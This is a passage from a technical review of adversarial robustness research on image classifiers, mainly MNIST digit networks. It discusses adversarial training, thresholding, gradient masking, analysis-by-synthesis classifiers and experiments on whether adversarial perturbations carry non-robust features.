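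The division also makes the attack stronger, because a change of 0.3 in brightness becomes a change of 0.97 in the rescaled input. With the same starting weights as before, the constant pixels could shift a linear score by about 1.8 instead of 0.56, or by 0.9 if the attacker can only brighten them. Any change that training makes to the average weight adds to this shift.

The hardest limit to deal with is that real images do not lie in a flat subspace. For example, a pixel to the left of centre may be black in almost every 1 but lie on the stroke of most 0s. In an attack on a 1, this pixel is background, and brightening it moves the image in a direction in which 1s hardly vary. But its weight has been well trained on the 0s and reflects a real difference between the classes. Most of the black around any particular digit is like this. A perturbation of the background is therefore weak evidence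 for leftover weights unless it falls on pixels that are black throughout the training set.

For the curved case, Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a small adversarial perturbation exists at right angles to the surface at a given image. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) likewise treats the existence of adversarial examples as unexplained, and notes that one group of researchers classed those that stay on the data as ordinary generalisation errors. A network that did not respond to off-data directions would still make such errors.

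## Digit classifiers trained to resist attack

Another way to find out what a baseline network responds to is to compare it with one trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues built the best-known example for MNIST in 2017, using adversarial training in which the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. This is a min-max problem, in which training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the maximum loss over allowed perturbations δ. The worst δ can change whenever θ does, but for smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that an ordinary training step on the image perturbed by the worst δ, with δ held fixed, still lowers that maximum. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily. Each training step used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point.

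The finished network classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of PGD, and 89.3% under a longer PGD attack with 20 restarts. A baseline network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under FGSM. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) later attacked their own baseline copy of this design with stronger methods, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to zero.

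Mądry and colleagues also trained the baseline network twice from different random starting weights and compared the two networks' gradients at the same test image. These gradients were somewhat correlated, while gradients at unrelated images were not. Leftover starting weights cannot produce this correlation, so at least part of the gradient that an attack on a baseline network follows comes from the data. That part could reflect useful features or chance patterns in the training set that both networks fitted.

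### A first layer that thresholds the image

The robust network is small enough to inspect. Its first layer has 32 filters, but training had reduced all except three of them to approximately zero, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

max(0, αx − β)

The output is zero until the pixel's brightness x exceeds β/α. An attacker who can add at most ε to x therefore cannot change the output when x is below β/α − ε. Training a second network from a different random start produced the same arrangement. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) lists the three weights as 1.34, 0.86 and 0.60 in one network and 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52 in the other.

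Thresholding works because MNIST images have black backgrounds and nearly white strokes. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, or lower one from 1 to no less than 0.7. Setting everything below 0.5 to 0 and everything else to 1 restores both exactly, whatever pattern the attacker chose.

The attacker can push only grey pixels, those between 0.2 and 0.8, across the cut. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) puts about 82% of MNIST's pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, which leaves about a tenth in between. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) counted how many pixels can cross. At ε = 0.15, 2.9% of pixels, about 23 per digit, can cross a single cut at 0.5. At the same ε, 6.1% can cross one of two cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. Those two cuts expose almost the same range of greys as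 a single cut at ε = 0.3, which is Mądry and colleagues' budget, so at that budget the attacker controls roughly 48 of the 784 pixels, mostly along the edges of strokes. The attacker can make a stroke slightly thicker or thinner but cannot write on the black background.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, added a thresholding layer to a network, changed nothing else, and got close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Their theory explains why thresholding works specifically for two-valued images. In one model, every pixel is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match its class's pattern. A linear classifier needs many more training examples to be robust than to be accurate, but thresholding the images first removes the difference, since it undoes any change smaller than 1. In the other model, pixel values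 follow a bell curve around the class average, so there is no empty gap in which to put a threshold. Robustness at a fixed ε then takes about √d times as many examples as accuracy does, up to constant and logarithmic factors, whatever the learning method.

In photographs of single objects on plain backgrounds, a threshold could remove the perturbation from the background but would destroy the object's shading. MNIST scores are therefore weak evidence about such images.

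Mądry and colleagues tried to build the tricks they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. One likely reason is that a thresholding filter protects only dark pixels. If an attack darkens a stroke from 1 to 0.7, both values are above the threshold, so the change passes through. The adversarially trained network has three copies of the image with different thresholds, and later layers could subtract one from another to get a response that is flat for both dark and bright pixels.

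The thresholding result shows that a network can read digits almost perfectly without the faint greys that defeat the baseline network. It doesn't show whether those greys resembled real features of digits, because thresholding removes them either way. It deletes a grey line at 0.3 across the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, which is a weak version of a real feature, as well as a meaningless scatter of grey dots.

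### The same network under other budgets

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, asked whether Mądry and colleagues' network had learned better features or had only adapted to the L∞ budget. They attacked the network under L∞, L2 and L0 (the number of pixels changed). They compared it with a plain convolutional network, the same kind of network with inputs thresholded at 0.5, and two versions of their own classifier, ABS. For each image and network, they ran many different attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that succeeded. The first number in each pair below is the median size of these perturbations, and the second is accuracy within the budget.

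| Network | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Binarised input | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS, binarised input | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

Binarising the input, without adversarial training, took the plain network from 0% to 64% under L∞ and gave it the same median as Mądry and colleagues' network. Under L2 it made the network slightly easier to fool. Flipping a fully black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, so an attack with an L2 length of 0.9 can flip only three of them. Grey pixels need much smaller changes. Coutinho and colleagues counted about 23 pixels within 0.15 of the binarisation threshold, and an attacker could flip all of them with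 an L2 length of at most 0.72. Successful L2 attacks on the binarised network therefore probably work mainly at the edges of strokes, perhaps with one or two extra pixels. Faint grey on the background is therefore only one of a plain network's weaknesses.

Coutinho and colleagues found much the same in a classifier that has no trained weights and instead checks whether small groups of bits appeared in its training data. An L2 attack of length 3 succeeded on 62% of digits with one bit per pixel and on 95% with six, which give the attacker more thresholds to cross. Clean accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point between the two.

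The adversarially trained network did worst of all under L0 attacks, where changing four pixels was typically enough to cause a misclassification. No attack during training could turn a black pixel white, so the network was never trained to discount bright pixels.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to measure a median L2 robustness above 5. Schott and colleagues corrected this to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels rather than gradients. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the difference to the model's threshold filters. Changing a black pixel has no effect until its value passes the threshold. Below that the gradient is zero, so PGD cannot detect that a larger change would work. Adversarial training had unintentionally produced this effect, known as gradient masking. However, such filters are not a dependable sign of masking, since *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union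 of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports no consistent relation between their number and masking.

In the simplest attack, Galloway and colleagues added the same constant to every pixel, which turns the black background grey and leaves the digit easy to read. The robust network did worse than an undefended one on this test, which included constants above 0.3. Its threshold relies on the background being close to 0, which is true of MNIST but not of images of digits in general.

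### Classifying by reconstruction

ABS stands for analysis by synthesis. Schott and colleagues trained ten separate generative networks, one on the images of each digit. Each one, G_c, turns a short code z into an image of its class c. To classify an image x, ABS searches for the code with which each network best reproduces it, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes and refining it with 50 gradient steps. The score for class c is essentially

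max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − (a penalty for unusual codes) ]

where σ is a constant, and the highest score wins.

This design prevents attackers from exploiting empty background. Suppose all ten networks draw a corner pixel black. Brightening it by t adds t² to every class's squared error, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. To change the answer, the attacker has to bring the image closer to something another class's network can draw. If we ignore the penalty, and the best reconstructions from the true class and the nearest wrong class are at distances d and d′ from the image, no perturbation shorter than (d′ − d)/2 can change the answer. Schott and colleagues included the penalty and calculated an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69.

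ABS did poorly under L∞ because a change of 0.23 to every pixel has, by the same formula, an L2 length of 6.4, nearly three times the length that ABS typically withstood.

Schott and colleagues also described the smallest L2 perturbations, which were almost imperceptible for the plain and binarised networks. Fooling Mądry and colleagues' network required clearly visible changes, but these made little sense as parts of digits. The changes that fooled ABS often did make sense, and the altered image was close to one that a person might read as either digit. These descriptions are the researchers' own judgements of sample images, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

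They do show that visible perturbations need not be meaningful. ABS's accuracy on clean images was also within 0.1 percentage points of the plain network's, so classifying MNIST digits does not require sensitivity to tiny changes. It is still unclear whether the tiny changes that affect the plain network carry information, because a faint pattern would hardly affect ABS's squared error, which is summed over 784 pixels, whether or not the pattern predicted the class. ABS may also be less robust than it appears. Its search step blocks the usual gradients, and although Schott and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it, a better one may exist. A preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

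### Pen strokes from regularised networks

Galloway and colleagues obtained digit-like patterns from ordinary convolutional networks, without a generative model or adversarial training. They used two versions of a small three-layer network, one with strong weight decay and one whose weights could take only two values. Starting from random noise, they took 100 gradient-sign steps of size 0.01 towards each digit in turn. Both versions turned the noise into plausible pen strokes. In the examples with reported figures, confidence was 35% to 52% with weight decay and 46% to 78% with two-valued weights. The same kind of test on an undefended network and on Mądry and colleagues' robust networks gave mostly unrecognisable images, which those networks classified with 100% confidence. A 3, a 4 and a 7 were almost identifiable in the images from one of the robust networks.

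These images show what raises a class score over many steps, but they are not adversarial perturbations of digits. They did not start from digits, and a hundred steps of 0.01 can take a pixel from black to white, far beyond the budgets above. The evidence for small changes to real digits comes from a linear classifier. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained one with weight decay and could see the average 3 in perturbed 7s and the average 7 in perturbed 3s.

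Still, regularisation alone brought out strokes, which suggests that the noise in a baseline network's patterns comes from how freely the network can fit the data, not from the digits. We can't tell from the pictures whether a baseline network has the same stroke features obscured by noise or has no such features.

Two-valued weights also do less for robustness than the pictures suggest. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) reported that binary networks resisted some attacks better than ordinary networks and were no worse against the others, but warned that some binary networks mask their gradients. *ARBiBench* (2023) notes that later work showed the robustness gained by adding randomness to such networks to be false. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that, on colour photographs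 and house numbers, networks with two-valued weights and activations withstood FGSM well, but a stronger L2 attack worked almost as well on them as on ordinary networks.

### Networks that miss real changes

A network can also be too insensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the usual budgets that alter the digit a person sees but not the network's answer. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

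At ε = 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Under L0, the automatic method changed the digit in 55% of cases, altering an average of 26 pixels in these cases.

Tramèr and colleagues then took the automatically altered images that people now read as a different digit and measured how often each network gave the new label. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave it for 33% of these images, plain ABS for 14%, and both Mądry and colleagues' network and the binarised version of ABS for none. Thresholding explains why the last two never gave the new label. A person can read a faint new stroke of brightness 0.3 on a black background, but a threshold of 0.5 erases it.

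Mathematical guarantees do not prevent this failure. One network was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within ε = 0.4. On the 50 hand-altered digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that no change within ε = 0.4 alters a digit's true class.

Training doesn't expose the problem because MNIST contains few images that lie between classes. A network can therefore do well using features that are robust but wrong. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, a high count is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changing black pixels by 0.4 doesn't affect it, but in handwriting generally the count is presumably a poor guide to the digit. Adding small rotations and shifts during adversarial training made networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained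 at large ε still did worse than an undefended one. Weight decay may do less harm. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), networks trained with it classified 86% of 100 such images correctly, against 74% for networks with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports training directly on altered digits, with better results when people supplied the labels.

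This is also the best evidence so far that baseline networks use real features of digits. The undefended network agreed with the new label people gave on 80% of the L0 images, where whole strokes appeared or vanished, and on a third of the L∞ images, where the changes were faint. It evidently responds to strokes, but it also responds to much else, and these experiments don't show how much of that predicts the class.

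### What the scores mean now

Much current work on MNIST aims for proofs, so that results don't depend on which attacks were tried. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.3. It reports both accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and certified accuracy, the share of digits for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy against AutoAttack, but it can be far lower, because a verifier may fail to find a proof even when no attack exists. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), one fast verifier certified 88% of digits at ε = 0.1 for a small network trained to suit it, but only 42% for another network trained to suit a different verifier.

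Resisting attacks under several kinds of budget at once proved harder than resisting attacks under one. When Tramèr and Boneh trained single networks against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together (L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes), accuracy against the three combined was only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking.

Higher scores at ε = 0.3 are not always better. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made examples suggest that an attacker can turn at least 26% of digits into a different digit within that budget. If so, a network that keeps its original answer on more than 74% of digits under attack must be giving the old answer for some images that now show a different digit. Mądry and colleagues' network had already passed 74% in 2017.

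## Networks trained only on perturbations

Thresholding networks and ABS both ignore faint changes to a digit, whether or not those changes carry information about its class. Ilyas and colleagues tested for that information directly by training new networks on images whose labels matched only an added perturbation, then testing those networks on clean images. Their result is the strongest evidence that perturbations contain features of the target class, though their own experiments used photographs rather than digits.

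### Definitions of a feature

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and rescaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

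average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this condition even with γ = 0, which means that under attack it points to the wrong class on average. The definitions do not involve human perception, so people may be able to see a non-robust feature. The definitions depend on the attack budget ε, so a feature that is robust at a small ε may be non-robust at a larger one.

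For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the attacker can do. Subtract the average image from every x and let f(x) = a·x / s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x. Under an L2 budget,

usefulness under attack = average of [ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

Suppose a feature reads a single pixel and has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and ε is 0.1. A perturbation can reduce the feature's usefulness by ε divided by the standard deviation of the pixel's brightness. If the pixel is near the centre of the frame and has a standard deviation of 0.4, this leaves 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the feature is robust. If the pixel is near the edge and has a standard deviation of 0.05, it leaves 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so the feature is not robust. Non-robust features therefore tend to lie along directions in which the images vary little, the same directions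 towards which Tanay and Griffin's classifiers tilted.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one gives a function that is both useful and non-robust. For example, a digit classifier may have leftover random weights on pixels that are always black. Its score correlates with the label because of the strokes, but a small change to the corners can shift the score because of the leftover weights. The score therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the attack changes only uninformative pixels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this point but replied that their experiment rules out such mixtures.

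### Relabelling the training images

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a baseline network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, and use targeted PGD to find a slightly altered image that the network assigns to t.
3. Give the altered image the label t and discard its true label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images, with ordinary training.
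5. Test the new network on clean test images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs grouped into nine broad classes of animal. On CIFAR-10, they limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5. If spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, a perturbation of that size changes each number by about two brightness levels out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels.

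The target classes were either random or shifted. A random target is drawn separately for each image. A shifted target is the next class in the list after the image's own, so for digits, every 3 gets the target "4" and every 4 gets "5".

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

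All four results for relabelled images are far above the roughly 10% that guessing would give, even though none of the labels in the shifted set, and few in the random set, matched what a person would see in the picture.

Shifted targets are a harder test than random targets. With random targets, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, so the new network only has to ignore it. When the targets are shifted, the visible content predicts the label perfectly during training but predicts the wrong label for every test image. A network that learned rules such as "if it looks like a 3, answer 4" would fit the training set without error and score close to zero on clean digits. The baseline for the 43.7% accuracy is therefore closer to 0% than to the 10% expected from random guessing.

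Ilyas and colleagues also shifted the labels of the test images in the same way, to measure how often the new network classified images by their visible content. It did so for 16.2% of them. Visible content and a fainter cue had both fitted the training labels, and the network relied more on the fainter cue.

A control experiment showed that relabelling alone does not produce the effect. It replaced the baseline network in the first two steps with an adversarially trained one. Perturbations of the same size seldom change that network's prediction, so they should carry little information about the target. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. On the shifted test labels, the new network scored 65.5%, so this time it had learned the visible content.

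Five network designs were then trained on the shifted images, which had been made with a single ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. The feature account predicts this link, because a design that picks up the same features as the ResNet-50 should both learn more from the images and be fooled more often by the perturbations.

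The test can detect useful features in a perturbation but cannot measure how much of the perturbation they make up, a limit that matters for simple backgrounds. If every perturbation towards 7 brightened one corner pixel, because of a leftover weight, and also added a faint feature of real 7s, the new network would learn both cues. The corner is always black in clean digits, so only the faint feature would help classify them, but the network would still do better than chance. A network can therefore score well even when the perturbations consist mostly of unstructured change.

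### Leakage of robust features

With random targets, the new network could also get a good score by learning from faint traces of robust features that a perturbation may contain, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues explained how this happens with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can change it by only 0.1 cannot reverse it, so the feature is robust. After random relabelling and an attack towards the new label, it takes these values:

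| Image | New label | Feature value | Value × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The average of the last column is 0.1, a weak positive correlation. A network that learned from it that a higher value means "cat" would classify every clean image correctly. If all cats are labeled "dog" and all dogs are labeled "cat", only the two middle rows remain and the correlation is −0.9. The robust feature now misleads the network, so a good score has to come from something else. Ilyas and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for including shifted targets.

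Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. A new linear classifier limited to those features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target images and 6.81% after training on the shifted ones. Goh concludes that leakage explains at least 23.5 of 88 points of accuracy, and calls this a weak lower bound because non-linear robust features might leak more. However, Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% accuracy for CIFAR-10, and the 88% matches their figure for Restricted ImageNet. If the 10% that guessing gives is subtracted from both 23.5% and 63.3%, leakage accounts for about a quarter of the effect. The true share could also be smaller, because Goh required the features to withstand changes of only 0.25, half the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

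Goh found no leakage with shifted targets and concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result. The control experiment is consistent with this conclusion. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network should contain little except faint robust features, and training on them with random targets gave 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's 23.5%.

Leakage is probably worse on digits, where an attack can easily add a faint grey version of a missing stroke.

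### How noise can carry class information

Many perturbations look like static, which makes it hard to believe that they contain features of anything. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how they can, for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They started from an earlier theorem. If the N training images are nearly at right angles to one another and training continues indefinitely, the network's answer to an image z has the same sign as

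λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + λ₂y₂(x₂·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z)

where every λ is positive. The network then classifies in the same way as a linear classifier whose weights are

q = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

The vector q is a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The best L2 perturbation towards class t = ±1 is ε·t·q/‖q‖, so it is also a weighted sum of these images.

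Such a sum need not look like any of the images in it. Kumano and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 original images that were themselves noise, each with 10,000 random pixel values between −1 and 1 and a random label. The dot product of one of these images with itself is about 3,333, and with any other image it is typically about 33, positive or negative. If all the λs are equal, the other 999 images together add roughly ±1,050 to an image's score, while the image's own term contributes 3,333 with the correct sign. The sum therefore classifies nearly every image correctly, even though it looks like static to a person.

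They then added perturbations to 10,000 new noise images, labelled each image with the random class its perturbation targeted, and trained a new network on them. The norm of each perturbation was a little over 1% of the norm of the image it was added to. The new network classified 99% of the original 1,000 images correctly, compared with 50% for a network trained on the same kind of noise without perturbations.

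But the labels in this experiment were random, so the original images contained no class pattern. The perturbations carried what the first network had memorized from its training set. A perturbation can evidently carry whatever a classifier relies on, including accidental patterns in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues provide better evidence for real features because they tested on clean images the first network had never seen.

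Kumano and colleagues also derived what a network learns from relabelled images. Its score for an image z has the same sign as

(Σ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ·z)) / (Σ λ′ₙ) + ε · (q·z) / ‖q‖

where tₙ is the target label of image n and the λ′s are the new network's weights on the images. The left-hand term comes from the visible content under its wrong labels. The right-hand term is the original classifier's score. With random targets, the contributions to the left-hand term have random signs and largely cancel, whereas every perturbation pushes in a consistent direction. This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, with images in place of pixels. Across 60,000 images, a cue that is only a hundredth as strong in each image can still win.

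The cancellation fails for a test image that closely resembles a few training images. It also fails with shifted targets, where Kumano and colleagues could show only that both terms grow at the same rate as the numbers of images and pixels increase.

MNIST digits do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the dot product of any two training images to be less than about 1/(3N) of an image's squared length, which is 1/180,000 for MNIST's 60,000 images. Two images of a 3 have a far larger dot product than that, and at most 784 images of 784 pixels can all be at exact right angles to one another. The theory also requires the perturbation budget to shrink in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of pixels. Kumano and colleagues list both restrictions as limitations. Another limitation for digits is that the theorem assumes endless training, which makes the starting weights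 irrelevant and so rules out the leftover weights that a rival explanation depends on.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed most of these restrictions. Its theory allows any training images, any perturbation budget and ordinary gradient attacks, but the number of hidden units must grow faster than the square of the number of pixels. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, with more weight on those that activate the same hidden units as the attacked image, plus a remainder that stays about the same size however long training lasts. The remainder presumably includes the contribution of the starting weights.

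### Digits, clothing and pure noise

Kumano and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using deeper networks than their theory covers. On MNIST the attack could make a change of L2 length 2.0, change every pixel by 0.3, or change ten pixels by any amount. The budgets for FashionMNIST were the same, except that the attack could change 35 pixels instead of ten. For CIFAR-10 the budgets were an L2 length of 0.5, a change of 0.1 to every pixel, or any change to 150 pixels. In a third version, they added the perturbations to images of pure noise, with random targets. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

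| Dataset and attack | Random targets | Shifted targets | On pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| MNIST, few pixels | 28.4% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| FashionMNIST, L2 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| FashionMNIST, L∞ | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| FashionMNIST, few pixels | 10.5% | 1.3% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.7% |
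| CIFAR-10, few pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.9% |

The most informative result for simple backgrounds comes from MNIST with shifted targets and an L2 attack. The new network classified 38.4% of clean digits correctly, even though every image in its training set was labeled as a different digit from the one visible. When the attack could change only ten pixels, the network learned from the visible digits instead and scored 0.7%. The 10.3% score under an L∞ attack is close to chance, but it may reflect some use of the perturbations, since a network that ignored them would have scored near zero.

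However, these budgets were large. Schott and colleagues typically needed an L2 length of only 1.1 to fool a plain network and 1.4 to fool the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. A perturbation of length 2.0 can contain visible pieces of strokes. Tramèr and colleagues could change the digit that people saw in 21% of images at an L∞ budget of 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The MNIST results are therefore good evidence that perturbations contain features of the target digit, but weaker evidence that people cannot see these features.

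The gap between random and shifted targets is also much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, at 54 points against 34 under L2. More leakage on digits would explain this, but so would the ease of learning visible digits, since a network may learn little else when they fit the labels.

The networks trained on noise images classified about 30% of real digits correctly. The noise contained no digits, so the underlying images can't have helped. Leakage could still explain the result, since a network could learn from a faint stroke drawn over static as well as from an invisible pattern. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at chance, and Kumano and colleagues suggest this may be because photographs differ too much from noise. With 35 altered pixels per image, the new network learned something from noise but nothing from real pictures of clothing. They suggest that so few pixels may not override the features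 of an object that fills much of the frame.

### Medical images

Medical images tend to have simpler backgrounds than holiday photographs, because the framing is standard and there is no scenery. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of small images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. The study used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage.

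Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% for retinal scans. But the adversarially trained networks scored higher than the baseline networks when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes. On degraded retinal scans, the adversarially trained network scored 60.9% and the baseline network 27.7%. Adversarial training made the network more robust to such changes on four of the five datasets.

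So these features help only as long as new images come from the same source and have the same quality. A faint texture among them could belong to diseased tissue, or it could come from a stain or scanner that happened to accompany one class. The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because its clean test images come from the same collection and contain the same coincidental patterns. Likewise, if the faint ripple that Yadav and Bottou found inside MNIST's strokes differed between digits, it would count as a useful feature in this experiment.

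### Training without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used another method from Ilyas and colleagues instead of the relabelled images. It starts from a randomly chosen image and alters it until it produces the same response in a trained network's last hidden layer as a training image x. The altered image then gets x's label. With a baseline network, the result contains mainly that network's non-robust features and still looks like the starting image. With an adversarially trained network, the result contains mainly robust features and looks more like x.

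On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues had found that new networks classified clean test images almost equally well after ordinary training on either set, with 87.7% accuracy for the non-robust set and 85.4% for the robust one. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0% for networks trained on the non-robust set and 21.9% for those trained on the robust set.

Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and non-robust feature sets by three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image. Masked image modelling hides patches and has the network fill them in, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest ratio across these methods and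 ordinary training was 0.79 for robust features on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13. Perturbations computed on a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. The comparison is imperfect because nobody planted the non-robust features, and they predict the labels of unaltered test images.

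Li and colleagues' results also fit the original definition better than their title suggests. A useful feature has to correlate with the label, and nothing in particular makes a method trained without labels keep a faint pattern that accounts for very little of the image. ABS is insensitive to faint patterns in digits for much the same reason. Li and colleagues did, however, undermine the idea that non-robust features are as much a part of the object as its shape, and that people merely overlook them.

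### Clean images on which the features mislead

A feature that is useful on average can still point to the wrong class for some images. For example, if a feature takes only the values +1 and −1 and has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, it points to the wrong class on 5% of images, even without an attack.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared baseline networks with adversarially trained networks of the same design and collected the clean images that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. These made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs for the six pairs of networks in their main comparison. For ResNet-50, there were 2,140 such images, compared with 5,002 that only the baseline network classified correctly.

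Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images with a low-pass filter corrected the baseline network's answer on 31.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the fine detail of these images onto other photographs that both networks had classified correctly, but this transferred the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges of all the photographs removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 others.

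They take this as evidence that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the shapes in a particular image. This is hard to reconcile with the relabelling experiment, which works only if perturbations contain patterns that mean the same thing in many images. Networks may well rely on both kinds of pattern.

Some of the effect is probably selection. Any two classifiers disagree on some images, many of them borderline, and almost any small change will reverse the prediction on some of these. The baseline ResNet-50's average confidence was 52% on the images it alone got wrong and 66% on those it alone got right, which fits this explanation. Comparing two baseline networks in the same way would show how much of the turnover is related to robustness. There should be less turnover on images with simple backgrounds, since zooming in on the centre also corrected many of the errors,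 and Zhang and colleagues suspect that many misleading details lie near the borders of the photographs.

### Weighing the feature account

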